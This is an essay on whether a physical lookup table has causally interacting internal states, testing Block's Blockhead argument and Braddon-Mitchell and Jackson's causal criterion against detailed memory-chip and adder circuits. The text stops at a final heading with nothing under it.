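# Whether a physical lookup table has causally interacting internal states

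## The lookup-table argument and the objection from its hardware

A lookup table is a device that produces its output by retrieving the entry stored for its input, or for the whole history of its inputs. With a printed table of square roots, for example, the reader finds 7 in one column and copies the number beside it without calculating anything. Philosophers of mind have long discussed an imaginary table large enough to hold a conversation, with a stored reply to anything a person might say at any point. Such a table could behave exactly like a thinker. Most people who hear of it conclude that it would not think, but it is hard to say why.

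One explanation of why a lookup table doesn't think is that a person's thoughts depend causally on her earlier thoughts, whereas the replies stored in a table don't affect one another. This explanation is harder to defend when the table is a physical object. A machine that answered people would need circuits to register each remark, a memory of the conversation so far and some means of finding the right entry, and earlier states of some of these parts would cause later states of others. Whether tables lack the causal interaction that thinkers have may then depend on how finely one describes them. The dispute concerns thought and intelligence. Consciousness is a separate matter, although several writers have used the same table to argue about it.

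### Block's machine

The standard version of the argument comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which attacks a view that grew out of the Turing test. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Because judges can be gullible or prejudiced, Block first strengthened the view to say that a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to produce sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. The word "capacity" covers thinkers who are paralysed or prefer to look stupid. "Intelligent" here means having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else.

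He then described a machine that has this capacity and, he thought, no intelligence. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite, though enormous. Suppose a team of programmers lists every one in which the second party's contributions are all sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and stores the list on tape. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. This continues until the hour is up.

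Besides this string-searcher, Block described a tree-searcher, for which the programmers write a single reply to each possible opening remark, then a single reply to each remark that could follow, and so on. Conversations that start the same way share a branch instead of each taking up its own stretch of tape. This *look-up tree* has one node for each possible conversation history. McDermott (2013) explains in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that the two designs are equivalent, though he defends the table against Block's verdict.

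Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". He compared it with a two-way radio. A radio gives sensible replies because an intelligent person at the far end hears the questions, whereas the programmers who thought up the table's replies finished their work before the conversation began and never hear the judge. Still, the table has a capacity to reply that the radio lacks, so Block concluded that a system's behaviour, even together with all the behaviour it would produce under other questioning, does not settle whether it is intelligent. Intelligence also depends partly on how the system produces the behaviour, a doctrine he called psychologism. Psychologism requires only that the behaviour not come from certain kinds of processing. It allows thinkers to work differently from humans, and Block was happy to count as intelligent some imaginary Martians with quite different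 psychological mechanisms.

Block considers the table unintelligent because its information processing is "of the most elementary sort". In a footnote, he denies that the basic reason is that its replies merely echo its programmers' intelligence. The machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced the same tape without any programmers. He thinks that thinkers have a "richness" of processing that the table lacks. He wished he could say more about this richness, and guessed that it might have something to do with applying abstract principles of problem solving and learning. His argument did not need a fuller account, since one can reject a definition of life that implies paper clips are alive without having a better one. But without that account, there is no measure of how elementary or rich a process is, and the same process can look elementary or complex depending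 on how closely one examines it.

### The causal diagnosis

According to Pautz and Stoljar in *Themes in Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness*, Frank Jackson gave the machine its usual name, Blockhead. He and David Braddon-Mitchell also tried to fill the gap that Block left.

In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson (2007) imagine chess experts choosing the best reply for Black to every legal opening move, then to every legal continuation, and so on. Someone with the complete diagram could play very good chess without any skill at the game. In principle, a similar tree could cover a person's whole life. It would list every distinguishable pattern of pressure, light and so forth that could reach the surface of a man called Jones in his first moment, with the response he would make to each, and continue for 150 years' worth of inputs. A body controlled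 by this tree would do whatever Jones would do. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson insist that everyone, whatever their theory of mind, must explain why such a creature is not intelligent. They do not think its lack of spontaneity explains this, since Jones lacks spontaneity too if determinism is true.

Their own account starts from the general claim that intelligence involves trains of thought in which earlier thoughts cause later ones in the right way. If a brain scientist uses a probe to make someone think of the crucial step in a proof, that step is no sign of the person's intelligence. Similarly, a state counts as the belief that if P then Q partly because, together with the belief that P, it tends to cause the belief that Q. The general requirement can be called the *causal-interaction criterion*: a system thinks only if its earlier internal states produce its later ones in the right way.

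They argue that a look-up tree does not meet this condition. At any moment one node is *active*, meaning the machine will search that node for the latest input and give the reply recorded there. The conversation so far determines only which node is active. The inputs and replies at that node have been there since someone built the machine, and they would have been the same if the conversation had gone differently.

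Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson hold that the content of a later thought depends in rich and complex ways on the content of earlier ones, and that a look-up tree lacks this dependence. Much of their argument rests on two comparisons. Someone who makes a sundial on Monday need do nothing extra to make it work on Tuesday, because the state that lets it tell the time on Monday is a major cause of its ability to do so the next day. The makers of a look-up tree have to write Tuesday's responses in separately. The tree is more like a recipe for roast duck that ends by referring the cook to another recipe for the sauce. Following the first recipe affects what the cook does next, but the contents of the second don't depend on the first.

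### States, interventions and grain

Michael Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, imagines replacing a brain with a computer that runs an enormous spreadsheet workbook. Each sheet has three columns. The computer finds the current input in the first column, outputs the response beside it in the second, and opens the sheet whose number is in the third. Pelczar notes that the workbook needs more than one sheet, because with only one, the same input would always produce the same response and the creature could never learn anything.

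The workbook is a *finite-state machine*, an abstract machine with a limited set of states and a rule giving the next state and output for each state and input. A *state* is a condition that a system can be in at a given moment and that, together with the input, settles what it does next. Here the state is which sheet is open. If s is the present state and i the present input, the rule consists of two functions:

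next state = F(s, i)

output = G(s, i)

The third column, taken over all the sheets, spells out F, and the second spells out G.

We can check the claim about nodes with an *intervention*, which means setting one internal variable by hand, leaving the rest of the mechanism alone, and seeing what changes downstream. If we overwrite one reply on sheet 40, every other sheet stays as it was. If we open sheet 41 where the rule calls for sheet 40, the entire later conversation may change. So the contents of the sheets don't depend on one another, but which sheet is open does depend on which sheets were open before and on the input.

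Pelczar, who thinks that Blockhead has a mind, takes this last dependence to be enough. In his view, the only potentially important difference from a brain is that all of Blockhead's possible dispositions are written down beforehand. He imagines that before his birth a demon wrote down in a notebook every disposition his brain could ever have. He argues that he would still have a mind, even if the demon consulted the notebook at each moment and put his brain into its next state accordingly. The first case, in which the notebook is never used, does not answer Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, because they object to where the contents of the active node come from. The second case is more relevant, but someone who thinks Blockhead has no mind may well say the same of a brain whose every change comes from a notebook.

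The underlying disagreement is about whether to count a node's contents or its being active as the table's state. History does not affect a node's contents, but history and the tree's layout completely determine whether the node is active. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson allow that nodes depend on the past in the "minimal sense" in which being active is part of a node's nature.

The *grain* of a description is how finely it divides a system into parts and states when tracing the causes inside it. The sundial comparison already relies on a choice of grain. If we treat the whole workbook as one object, as we naturally do with a sundial, its state on Monday causes its state on Tuesday, with nothing added overnight. It looks like a pile of unrelated recipes only if we divide it into sheets and ask whether one sheet produced another.

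### The granularity objection

A finer grain brings a more serious problem, which can take the form of an argument.

1. A system thinks only if its earlier internal states produce its later ones in the right way.
2. Lookup tables do not think, and the reason is that their internal states do not interact in this way.
3. Any table that actually replies to remarks is a physical device. It has to register the remark, keep a record of the conversation, select the matching entry and send it out.
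4. At a grain fine enough to show those operations, the device has many internal states, and earlier ones cause later ones.
5. So a table meets or fails the criterion according to the grain of the description.
6. Whether a thing thinks does not vary with anyone's choice of description.
7. So the criterion cannot explain why tables do not think, unless something independent of that choice fixes the grain at which to apply it.

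Informal versions have been around for some time. Corbin (2001), in *Re: Can Pure Lookup Tables Be Conscious?*, quotes an exchange about consciousness in which one member of a mailing list credits another with the idea that the "address update" in a table lookup would itself constitute the evolution of a conscious mind. The blogger julianrdcosta also defends premise 3, in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, by pointing out that an abstract table has no input-output behaviour without hardware to implement it. The hardware could be almost anything, such as a memory chip in which a circuit turns an address into a signal that selects one row, or a clerk doing the same job with a filing cabinet.

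The weak step is from 4 to 5. A defender of the criterion can grant that the selecting machinery contains many causes and effects but deny that they are of the right kind, because they serve to find a reply and play no part in working out what it should be. This answer is natural and fits what Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson write about content. But the defence then depends entirely on the phrase "in the right way", and the defender has to be able to tell whether a given wire or register's effect on the next one belongs to finding a reply or to working one out, which a list of voltages does not settle.

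The same difficulty arises if we start with brains. We can treat a brain as having a single total state at each moment, covering every neuron, and then the workbook's equation, next state = F(s, i), applies to it too. A person's history determines which total state her brain is in, but physics and chemistry determine what a brain in that state would do next, and the answer would be the same even if her brain had never entered that state. At this level of description, the only thing that varies is which state is "active", so the brain looks as static as Blockhead.

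Describing a system by its total states has a precedent in functionalism, the theory that causal roles define mental states. Its simplest machine version identified mental states with the total states of a Turing machine, as Block recounts in *Troubles with Functionalism*. At this coarse level, even a brain is one total state following another, whereas a physical lookup table described in finer detail has many interacting parts. Someone who wants to say that the brain has causally interacting internal states and the table doesn't may be describing the brain finely and the table coarsely.

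A satisfactory reply must name a grain, or a rule for finding one, and apply it to every system alike. At that grain, tables should lack the required interaction, or else the criterion lets in things it was meant to exclude, a fault that Block calls liberalism. Brains should have this interaction, and so should artificial neural networks, in which many simple units pass signals to one another through weighted connections. (The criterion is only a necessary condition, so a network could meet it and still not think.) There must also be some reason for choosing the grain besides getting these results.

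Choosing a grain because tables fail at it would be ad hoc, an objection Block himself raised against a different proposal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had told Block that he favoured the behavioural view with the added condition that an intelligent system must avoid an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step of a task multiplies the resources needed. Block objected that this condition was ad hoc because it ruled out one counterexample but gave no assurance that there would not be others. His candidate for another was a computer that imitates a person by calculating the paths of all the particles in her body.

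Some philosophers would drop the requirement that lookup tables fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, it is not obvious that Blockhead lacks intelligence, since it at least processes information, and Pelczar goes further. Their position would gain some support if no one could find a principled grain. That would not be enough to establish it, because Block judged that Blockhead lacks intelligence before anyone had offered the causal explanation, and his judgment could still be right if that explanation failed.

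### A machine that nobody could build

The full-sized table could not physically be built, because the number of possible conversations multiplies with every turn. Stuart Shieber's *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) reports a calculation from the laws of physics on which no memorizing machine could pass a Turing test of more than a few seconds. If so, a long and sensible conversation is excellent evidence that something other than a table is producing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry accordingly considers the view that, given the laws of nature, passing the test is sufficient for intelligence, even if it is not logically sufficient.

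julianrdcosta presses a similar point against Erik Hoel, who had used lookup tables to argue that language models are not conscious: nobody can observe the behaviour of a table that will not fit in the galaxy. Hoel replied that his argument needs only a well-defined table, and that science would be crippled if a hypothetical machine counted against a theory only when somebody had the resources to build it.

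Whether the machine can be built in practice has no bearing on what thinking is. Block attacked a claim about the concept of intelligence, and a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. He added that the obstacles to building the machine are physical limits on how much information fits into a given space, and that a world without those limits could have the same laws of human psychology as ours. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson agree, and they also deny that the intuition about Blockhead depends on a far-fetched case. The intuition extends the everyday judgement that a person who can give a square root only by looking it up does not fully understand what a square root is.

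The size of the table hardly matters to the granularity objection. The imaginary machine would have to select its entries somehow, in whatever universe it existed, so premise 3 applies to it too. Small lookup tables are already sold as ordinary chips. A memory of 100 cells, to use julianrdcosta's example, can hold all the products of two single digits. Nobody supposes that these chips think, but an engineer can intervene on one part of such a chip and measure the effect on the others to find out how much causal interaction a real table contains at each grain.

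## A memory chip that holds an addition table

Suppose a chip adds two whole numbers from 0 to 3 by looking up their sum. Each number takes two bits in binary. The bits of the first number are a1 and a0, and those of the second are b1 and b0, with the twos bit first and the ones bit second. There are 16 possible ordered pairs of numbers, and their sums run from 0 to 6, which takes three bits. So the chip needs 16 rows of three storage cells, or 48 cells, which the manufacturer fills in beforehand. The sums 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 have separate rows, which both hold 101, or 5 in binary.

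IBM's 1620, a small scientific computer of the 1960s, added numbers this way. It used lookup tables instead of adding circuits, which earned it the nickname CADET, for "Can't Add Doesn't Even Try" (Columbia University Computing History). According to IBM's manual (1965), its main memory held the sums of all pairs of decimal digits at addresses 00300 to 00399. To add 5 and 2, the machine put the two digits after the prefix 003 and read the 7 stored at address 00352.

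### One lookup, step by step

McGraw Hill's *Semiconductor Memory Design* describes the basic layout that most memory chips share. The cells form a grid. A *word line* runs along each row and, when active, selects the cells in that row. *Bit lines* run down the columns and carry the stored values out. A circuit beside the grid, the *decoder*, turns an address into a signal that selects one row.

A request for 2 + 3 arrives as 10 and 11. The chip first copies these four bits into its address latch, a set of one-bit stores that holds them steady while the rest of the chip responds.

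The decoder could consist of 16 gates with four inputs each, one gate for each row. But gates with many inputs are slow, and many of these gates would test the same combinations of bits, so designers usually decode in two stages. For a four-bit address, Harvey Mudd College's *Lecture 15* shows two predecoders, each of which takes two of the bits and raises exactly one of four wires. In the addition chip, one predecoder takes the low bits, a0 and b0, and the other takes the high bits, a1 and b1. For 2 + 3, the low bits are 0 and 1 and the high bits are both 1, and each predecoder raises the wire for its combination. (The low predecoder's wire for two 1s goes high exactly when someone adding on paper would carry.)

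Each of the 16 word lines has its own AND gate, which takes one wire from each predecoder and goes high only if both inputs are high. Only the gate for 2 + 3 has two high inputs, so only that word line goes high. Each predecoder wire leads to four gates. In McGraw Hill's larger example, with a six-bit address, 12 predecoder wires serve 64 word lines, and each wire leads to 16 gates.

What happens next depends on the type of memory. In static RAM, a common type, each cell stores its bit in two inverters connected in a loop. An inverter turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, so each inverter keeps the other as it is, and the loop holds its bit for as long as the power is on. Every column has two bit lines, which the chip charges to a high voltage before the lookup. When the word line goes high, it connects the three cells in its row to their bit lines, and the bit in each cell determines which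 of its two lines the cell starts to drain. A sense amplifier detects the voltage difference between the two lines once it reaches about 150 to 200 millivolts, and turns it into a full-strength 1 or 0. The output latch then holds the answer, 101.

We can count the chip's internal states by counting the parts that hold or carry a single bit.

| Part of the chip | States | States that can change with the input |
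|---|---|---|
| Address latch | 4 | 4 |
| Predecoder wires | 8 | 8 |
| Word lines | 16 | 16 |
| Storage cells | 48 | 0 |
| Output latch | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 79 | 31 |

The four bits in the address latch determine all 31 changeable states. In principle, 31 two-valued parts could combine in more than two billion ways, but this chip settles into only 16 of them.

Changing one part at a time shows how the parts depend on one another. If we change the middle cell in the row for 2 + 3 from 0 to 1, the chip answers 7 to that request but still answers the other 15 correctly, including 3 + 2. If we hold down the predecoder wire for a0 = 0 and b0 = 1, the chip can no longer answer 0 + 1, 0 + 3, 2 + 1 or 2 + 3. If we flip b0 in the latch while the chip is answering 2 + 3, two predecoder wires change, then two word lines, then one bit of the output, and the answer becomes 4. So the parts that change during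 a lookup affect one another in sequence, whereas changing a cell affects only the output, and only when its own row is active.

### Two ways to hold a conversation

Once a new request enters the addition chip's latch, nothing remains of the old one. A table that can hold a conversation needs a record of the conversation so far, and there are two basic ways to provide it.

One is a *history buffer*, which stores what has been said so far. The machine adds each new remark to the buffer and compares the whole contents with the histories in its table, as Block's string-searcher does. Harvey Mudd College's *Lecture 16* describes hardware suited to this job, called content-addressable memory. It presents a search key to all its rows at once, and each row has a match line that shows whether the row contains the key. A further wire goes high if no row matches. McDermott points out that if the machine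 has a single fixed reply to each history, the history need only include the judge's remarks, because they determine the machine's replies. A machine that picks at random among several sensible replies, as Block's string-searcher does, also has to record what it said.

The other is a pointer, a small memory that holds only the number of the active node, like the number of the open sheet in Pelczar's workbook. The machine joins this number to the new remark to form an address, and the entry there contains the reply and the pointer's next value. All About Circuits' *Finite State Machine* describes the same arrangement as feedback from a memory's data outputs to its address inputs. Any finite-state machine can take this form, according to course notes from Georgetown University.

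Neither record needs to be large. McDermott estimates that a table for an hour's conversation would have about 10^17,500 nodes. Each extra bit in a pointer doubles the number of nodes it can distinguish, so a pointer of about 58,000 bits, or seven kilobytes, could pick out any of them. A buffer for 50 remarks of up to 500 characters, at seven bits per character, would take 175,000 bits.

The two designs store different information about past inputs, which is easiest to see in a smaller machine. Computation Structures' *Finite State Machines*, a text for a course at MIT, describes an electronic lock that opens when the last four digits entered are 0, 1, 1, 0. The buffer version stores the last four digits and compares them with the combination. The pointer version has five states, one for each number of combination digits matched so far, from zero to four. Its pointer takes three bits and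 the new digit takes one, so its table has 16 rows, the same number as the addition chip's table.

Suppose one person enters 0, 1, 1, 1 and another enters 1, 1, 1, 1. The buffers now hold different digits, but the pointer is back at its starting state in both cases. Both locks stay shut, and no later input can reveal the difference, because the next digit pushes the oldest one out of the buffer. So the buffer keeps a trace of the first digit that has no effect on later behaviour, while the pointer keeps no trace of it. Neither design retains anything about a digit entered five or more steps ago.

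In a complete look-up tree for conversations, every history leads to its own node, so any difference in what the judge has typed changes both the pointer and the buffer. Programmers could save space by merging nodes, and Computation Structures gives the rule for doing this safely: two states are equivalent if they give the same outputs and every input takes them to equivalent states. If the machine would continue in exactly the same way after "Hi" as after "Hello", programmers could merge the two nodes, and the pointer would no longer record which greeting the judge used. McDermott assumes that each remark reaches the machine in one piece, so neither design has a record to draw on if the judge types one sentence slowly and another quickly, then asks which was which.

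The traces also affect later replies in different ways. Suppose the judge mentions a dog in the first remark and asks about it in the twentieth. In the buffer design, the word "dog" is still in the buffer and directly helps select the reply. The remarks stored after it would have been the same if the judge had mentioned a cat. The pointer design doesn't store the word anywhere. Mentioning a dog led to one node and not another, which affected the next node, and so on through 19 successive values of the pointer.

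### Earlier states that cause later ones

The addition chip contains the kind of causal chain that the granularity objection relies on. The latch acts on the predecoders, the predecoders on the word lines, and the word lines on what the cells send to the output. A defender of the causal-interaction criterion might call this a single pass from input to output, unlike a train of thought. But in the pointer design, the chain continues from one remark to the next, because the old pointer and the new remark together cause the new pointer. The IBM 1620 had a simple version of this dependence. When it added 185 and 52, the entry for 8 + 5 was a 3 with a flag that marked a carry, and the flag changed the address of the next lookup from 00310 to 00311.

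A further difficulty is that the criterion could separate the buffer design from the pointer design, although both give the same replies from the same stored entries and hardly anyone would say that only one of them thinks. In the buffer design, the traces lie side by side without altering one another, and they act together only when the machine compares the whole history with its table. In the pointer design, the effect of each remark depends on the state that earlier remarks produced. If the criterion requires past events to interact inside the machine, one could therefore say that only the pointer design meets it.

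### Fixed contents and a changing pointer

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson answer that only the choice of active node varies, which is why *Four Challenges to Functionalism* calls a look-up tree mostly static. In the addition chip, the static part is the 48 cells. Their answer may identify a real difference between tables and thinkers, or it may just fail to count the latch, decoder and pointer.

The addition chip's decoder isn't specific to addition. The lock's table has 16 rows, and so does a table in Harvey Mudd College's slides that steers a robot ant out of a maze. The same decoder could serve all three. It would raise the same word line for the same four bits whether the row held a sum, an instruction to the lock or a movement of the ant's legs. To turn one machine into another, an engineer would only have to rewrite the cells and reconnect the inputs and outputs. So the decoder determines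 which row the chip reads but doesn't affect what the row contains. This gives some support to the idea that the chip finds an answer without working one out.

But that is a different point from the contents being fixed. The gates of an ordinary adding circuit are fixed too, and so are the weights of a language model while it is answering. In any such device, signals change while the structure that guides them stays the same. When Computation Structures describes the lock, "state" means what is in the pointer. The memory that holds the table counts as logic, and a designer can replace it with gates that give the same results. In this usage, "only the active node varies" means that only the machine's state varies, which is true of every machine that follows a fixed rule. Similarly, a later node exists in advance only in the sense that the rule already covers the case.

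The stored contents also look fixed only at a certain level of detail. When a word line connects a static RAM cell to its bit lines, the voltage on the side that holds a 0 rises a little. If it rose too far, the cell would flip and lose its bit, so designers size the transistors to prevent this. McGraw Hill's worked example allows a rise of 0.1 volts. The 1620 stored its digits in magnetic cores, and reading a core erases it. According to IBM's manual, the machine regenerated the digits and wrote them back after reading them, so each lookup in the addition table physically rewrote the entry it used. Reading a read-only memory may cause no such change, since the simplest kind stores each bit as the presence or absence of a transistor.

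All three kinds of memory could hold the same table and give the same answers, and it would be strange if replacing one with another turned a thinker into a non-thinker. A defender of the criterion therefore has a reason to ignore these small electrical and magnetic changes and describe the cells only by the bits they hold, which stay fixed. But that reason does not justify ignoring the address latch, the decoder and the pointer, because they also hold or carry bits, and those bits change.

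The argument from the decoder also has a weakness, because a decoder can do part of the addition. The patent *Compact data lookup tables* describes circuits that partly combine the two numbers before they form an address. In our small chip, each predecoder could have three wires instead of four, one each for no 1s, a single 1 and two 1s, regardless of which number a single 1 came from. The table would then need only nine rows and 27 cells, and 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 would share a row. This decoder would not work for the lock, because it would confuse the new digit with a bit of the pointer. A designer can move more and more of the work from the cells to the circuits that select them, with no obvious point at which the chip stops looking up the sum and starts computing it.

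Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson are still right that an ordinary table is distinctive, since its entries do not depend on one another. But calling the table static does not capture this independence. The independence also does not show that the pointer's effects are of the wrong kind, since the pointer depends on earlier nodes and determines the next one.

### Why the number of states cannot settle it

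A simpler way to keep the criterion would be to require many interacting states, since thinkers perhaps have far more of them than tables do. This would also give a way to measure the "richness" that Block could not define.

An adding circuit shows why the number of interacting states is a poor test, since by that test looking up a sum would be closer to thinking than calculating it. Sonoma State University describes the standard design, in which a chain of small circuits each adds one pair of bits and passes a carry to the next. A version for two-bit numbers needs two gates for the low bits and five for the high bits. With the four input bits, that makes 11 states, including the three bits of the answer. The addition table has 79, or 31 if we count only those that can change. The table also has more connections. Its predecoders and word-line gates have 48 inputs in total, whereas the adder's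 seven gates have 14.

The gap widens as the numbers get longer. McGraw Hill describes a memory of 65,536 cells that takes a 16-bit address and outputs one bit. Nine of these memories, with 589,824 cells in total, could hold the sums of all pairs of eight-bit numbers. An adding circuit built like the small one does the same job with 53 states. We also can't exclude tables by setting a threshold. A table for an hour's conversation would need far more wires to select among its 10^17,500 nodes than a brain has neurons, so it would pass any threshold that a brain could pass.

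The count also depends on how the designer arranges the chip. McGraw Hill's memory has 256 word lines with 256 cells on each, and a second decoder that chooses among the columns. We could rearrange the addition table in the same way, with four word lines and four wires that each select a group of three columns. An active word line would then bring out four sums at once, and the column wires would let only one of them through. The chip would hold the same 48 bits and give the same answers, but have 15 changeable states instead of 31. Including more parts would change the count too. The table above leaves out the bit lines, for example, and the word-line drivers shown in a diagram in UT Austin's *EE382M-8 Class Notes* (2017).

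An engineer can also easily add interacting states that do nothing useful. Memory chips sometimes need to delay a signal slightly, and an even number of inverters in a row will do this, according to McGraw Hill. Each inverter changes the next, and the last one outputs the same bit that went into the first. Putting a million inverters between a light switch and its lamp would only make the lamp come on slightly later.

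## An adding circuit compared with the addition table

The adding circuit has fewer internal states than the addition table, yet most people would say only the circuit works out its answers. If they are right, the difference must lie in what the states do. The carry is the obvious state to examine, because the circuit passes it from each column of the sum to the next.

### A wire that always matches the carry

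To add 1 + 3, or 01 + 11 in binary, the circuit uses two of its seven gates for the ones column. An XOR gate, which outputs a 1 when its two inputs differ, gives the ones bit of the answer, which is 0. An AND gate gives the carry, which is 1 because a0 and b0 are both 1. The other five gates count the 1s among a1, b1 and the carry. There are two, so the twos bit is 0, the fours bit is 1, and the answer is 100, or 4. The carry is the only input these five gates get from the ones column. They do the same thing for 2 + 2 as for 2 + 3, because both sums have the same a1 and b1 and a carry of 0.

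The addition table seems to contain the same state, because the wire for two 1s in its low predecoder, the (1,1) wire, always has the same value as the carry. An engineer who could only watch the two wires could not tell them apart. If she connected the table's wire to the adder's upper gates in place of the carry, the adder would still give the right answers.

### Setting the wire by hand

Two variables can always agree and still have different effects. James Woodward discusses this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, a survey of the view that causes are potential means of changing their effects. Air pressure affects both a barometer's reading and the weather, so low readings go with storms, but moving the needle doesn't cause a storm.

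The entry makes the same point with pairs of equations. In a simplified version, one system obeys y = 2x and z = x + 3y, while another obeys y = 2x and z = 7x. Anyone who only observes x, y and z will see the systems always agree. But if someone sets y by hand, z changes only in the first system.

For Woodward, an intervention on a variable must replace whatever normally sets it, affect the outcome only through that variable, and leave the outcome's other causes as they were. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) apply this idea to logic circuits in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They treat each gate's output as a variable, and fixing that output cuts its dependence on the gate's inputs.

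In the adder, switching the carry on by hand adds 2 to the answer in all 12 cases where it was off. Switching it off subtracts 2 in the other four.

If we only raise the (1,1) wire in the table, the correct wire stays high too, and two rows become active at once. So we also have to lower the correct wire, which means treating the four low wires as a single variable with four possible values. The chip then reads the row for a pair of numbers with the same high bits but with both low bits equal to 1. Given 2 + 3, it reads the row for 3 + 3 and outputs 6.

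| Low bits of the two numbers | Cases | Adder with the carry switched on | Table with the (1,1) wire active instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 4 | Adds 2 | Adds 2 |
| One 0 and one 1 | 8 | Adds 2 | Adds 1 |
| Both 1 | 4 | Carry already on | Wire already active |

Switching on the adder's carry makes it output 7 for 2 + 3, although no two numbers from 0 to 3 add up to 7. Swapping the table's wires can never produce a 7, because no row contains one. Changing a stored cell can produce a 7, but it changes only one of the table's 16 answers, whereas switching on the carry also makes the adder output 7 for 3 + 2.

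### Counting only intermediate results

These differences support a stricter causal-interaction criterion, which counts an internal variable only if it carries a computed intermediate result and plays that role when we intervene on it. Variables that restate the input or select an answer do not count. The adding circuit's carry therefore counts, but the table's address latch, predecoder wires and word lines do not. A million inverters between a switch and a lamp would not count either, because each inverter's output only restates its input.

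The proposal also treats the two kinds of conversational table alike. A history buffer records the conversation word for word. In a complete look-up tree, where every history has its own node, the pointer records it as a number. If we change the pointer by hand, the machine continues as it would have after a different conversation, just as the addition chip gives the stored answer to a different sum. The electronic lock's pointer, by contrast, is an intermediate result, because it keeps only the number of digits matched so far.

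But the experiment with the table's wires can be interpreted another way. The swap adds 2 to the answer when both low bits were 0, and 1 when one of them was already 1. We would expect this if the low wires carried the total of the ones column and the swap set that total to 2. The wires for (0,1) and (1,0) would both stand for a total of 1, and exchanging them never changes the answer. So one could describe the chip as adding each column and then combining the totals, and no swap of wires would contradict this description.

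To exclude it, the proposal needs an exact definition of "restate". A natural definition is that a variable restates the input if its value always reveals the part of the input it depends on. The low predecoder has a separate wire for each combination of low bits, so its four wires together preserve those bits. The word lines distinguish all 16 pairs of numbers. The stored contents make 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 equivalent, and the cells' output is already the answer. If an engineer refilled the cells with the results of subtraction, the same wires would no longer behave like column totals.

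Taken alone, the (1,1) wire loses information, since a low value leaves three possibilities open, but it does not act like a carry. Suppose the table is in a simple read-only memory, where an output bit is 1 if any active row holds a 1 in that column. Raising the (1,1) wire without lowering the correct one adds 2 to the answer in six cases and 4 in the other six. The four wires together do behave like a column total, but they lose no information.

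The rearranged chip, in which each active word line brings out four sums at once, is harder to exclude. Suppose the two high bits choose the word line. The rows for (0,1) and (1,0) hold the same four sums, so even before the low bits select a sum, the lines that carry the sums no longer indicate which number had the 1. A defender can reasonably reply that these lines hold four finished answers and the chip only has to select one. The chosen sum reaches the output unchanged, whereas the adding circuit's carry must first combine with the high bits.

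Geiger and colleagues show that one can also invent intermediate results by redefining the variables. They describe a circuit that computes its answer directly from all four of its inputs. Another part of the circuit registers whether the first two inputs match, but has no effect on the answer. They combine this part with the part that holds the answer to define a new variable, which registers whether the last two inputs match. In the new description, the circuit seems to compare each pair of inputs and then combine the two results.

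The new description loses no information, and its predictions are correct for a suitable set of operations on the circuit. But some of those operations make one part copy another instead of setting a part to a chosen value. The proposal can avoid such inventions by requiring each intermediate result to have its own parts of the device, so that we can set it without rewiring anything. Geiger and colleagues define a stricter kind of mapping, called constructive abstraction, that meets this requirement.

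A stricter requirement, that an intermediate result take the same physical form whenever it has the same value, would exclude too much. In a small artificial network that Geiger and colleagues describe, the result "these two inputs differ" takes one form when the first input is larger and another when the second is larger. The network still loses some information, because it registers 0 and 0 the same way as 1 and 1.

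Intermediate results matter for reasons unrelated to Blockhead, which partly answers the charge that the proposal is ad hoc. The carry explains why one fault in the adder produces a pattern of wrong answers. It also explains why the circuit is easy to extend. To add three-bit numbers, an engineer connects five more gates to the existing carry output, whereas the table needs 64 rows instead of 16.

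### From the table to the adder in small steps

*Logic minimisation* is the search for a smaller circuit that gives the same outputs. It can turn the addition table into the adder in small steps, so a defender of the proposal has to say at which step the verdict changes.

Engineers often begin by replacing a memory with a programmable logic array, a grid in which each row responds to a pattern of input bits and can ignore some of them. Ken Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, examined one from Intel's Pentium processor under a microscope. The array replaces a table of 2,048 entries but uses only 112 rows, one of which supplies 64 entries. Shirriff explains that a read-only memory activates exactly one row at a time, while a logic array may activate one, several or none. He also found that no particular transistors correspond to a particular entry. Such a device may have no single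 cell that, if flipped, would make only one answer wrong.

The same method shrinks the addition table. We can drop the row for 0 + 0 because it holds only 0s. The four sums in which a1 and b1 are both 1 all have a 1 in the fours column, so one row that ignores the low bits can supply it. Continuing this way reduces the table to 11 rows: two for the ones bit, six for the twos bit and three for the fours bit.

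This array has no carry. Four of its rows check that a0 and b0 are both 1, but each does so separately, while also checking the high bits. Four others check that a particular low bit is 0. The next step gives "a0 AND b0" its own gate and connects that gate's output to these rows in place of the low bits. Simplifying the upper part then produces the seven-gate adder.

The carry appears when we add that gate and make the connections, and even this can happen gradually. Suppose we first connect only the four rows that need both low bits to be 1, then switch the new wire on by hand in the 12 cases where it was off. This adds 2 to the answer in six cases and 4 in the other six. Once we have connected the other four rows as well, it adds 2 in all 12.

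So the proposal classifies each variable separately, and a circuit can have a few intermediate results or many. The row that checks whether a1 and b1 are both 1 ignores the low bits, and it already does the same job as one of the adder's upper gates before there is any carry. This is a problem only for someone who expects a sharp boundary between looking up and computing, but it does limit what we can learn about thought from the proposal. If programmers merge the nodes for "Hi" and "Hello" in a complete look-up tree, the pointer no longer records which greeting was used, and so it has a very slight claim to be an intermediate result. Nobody would say that the machine had begun to think. A thinker must need more than one such result, and the adder doesn't show how many or what kind.

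### Circuits built out of small tables

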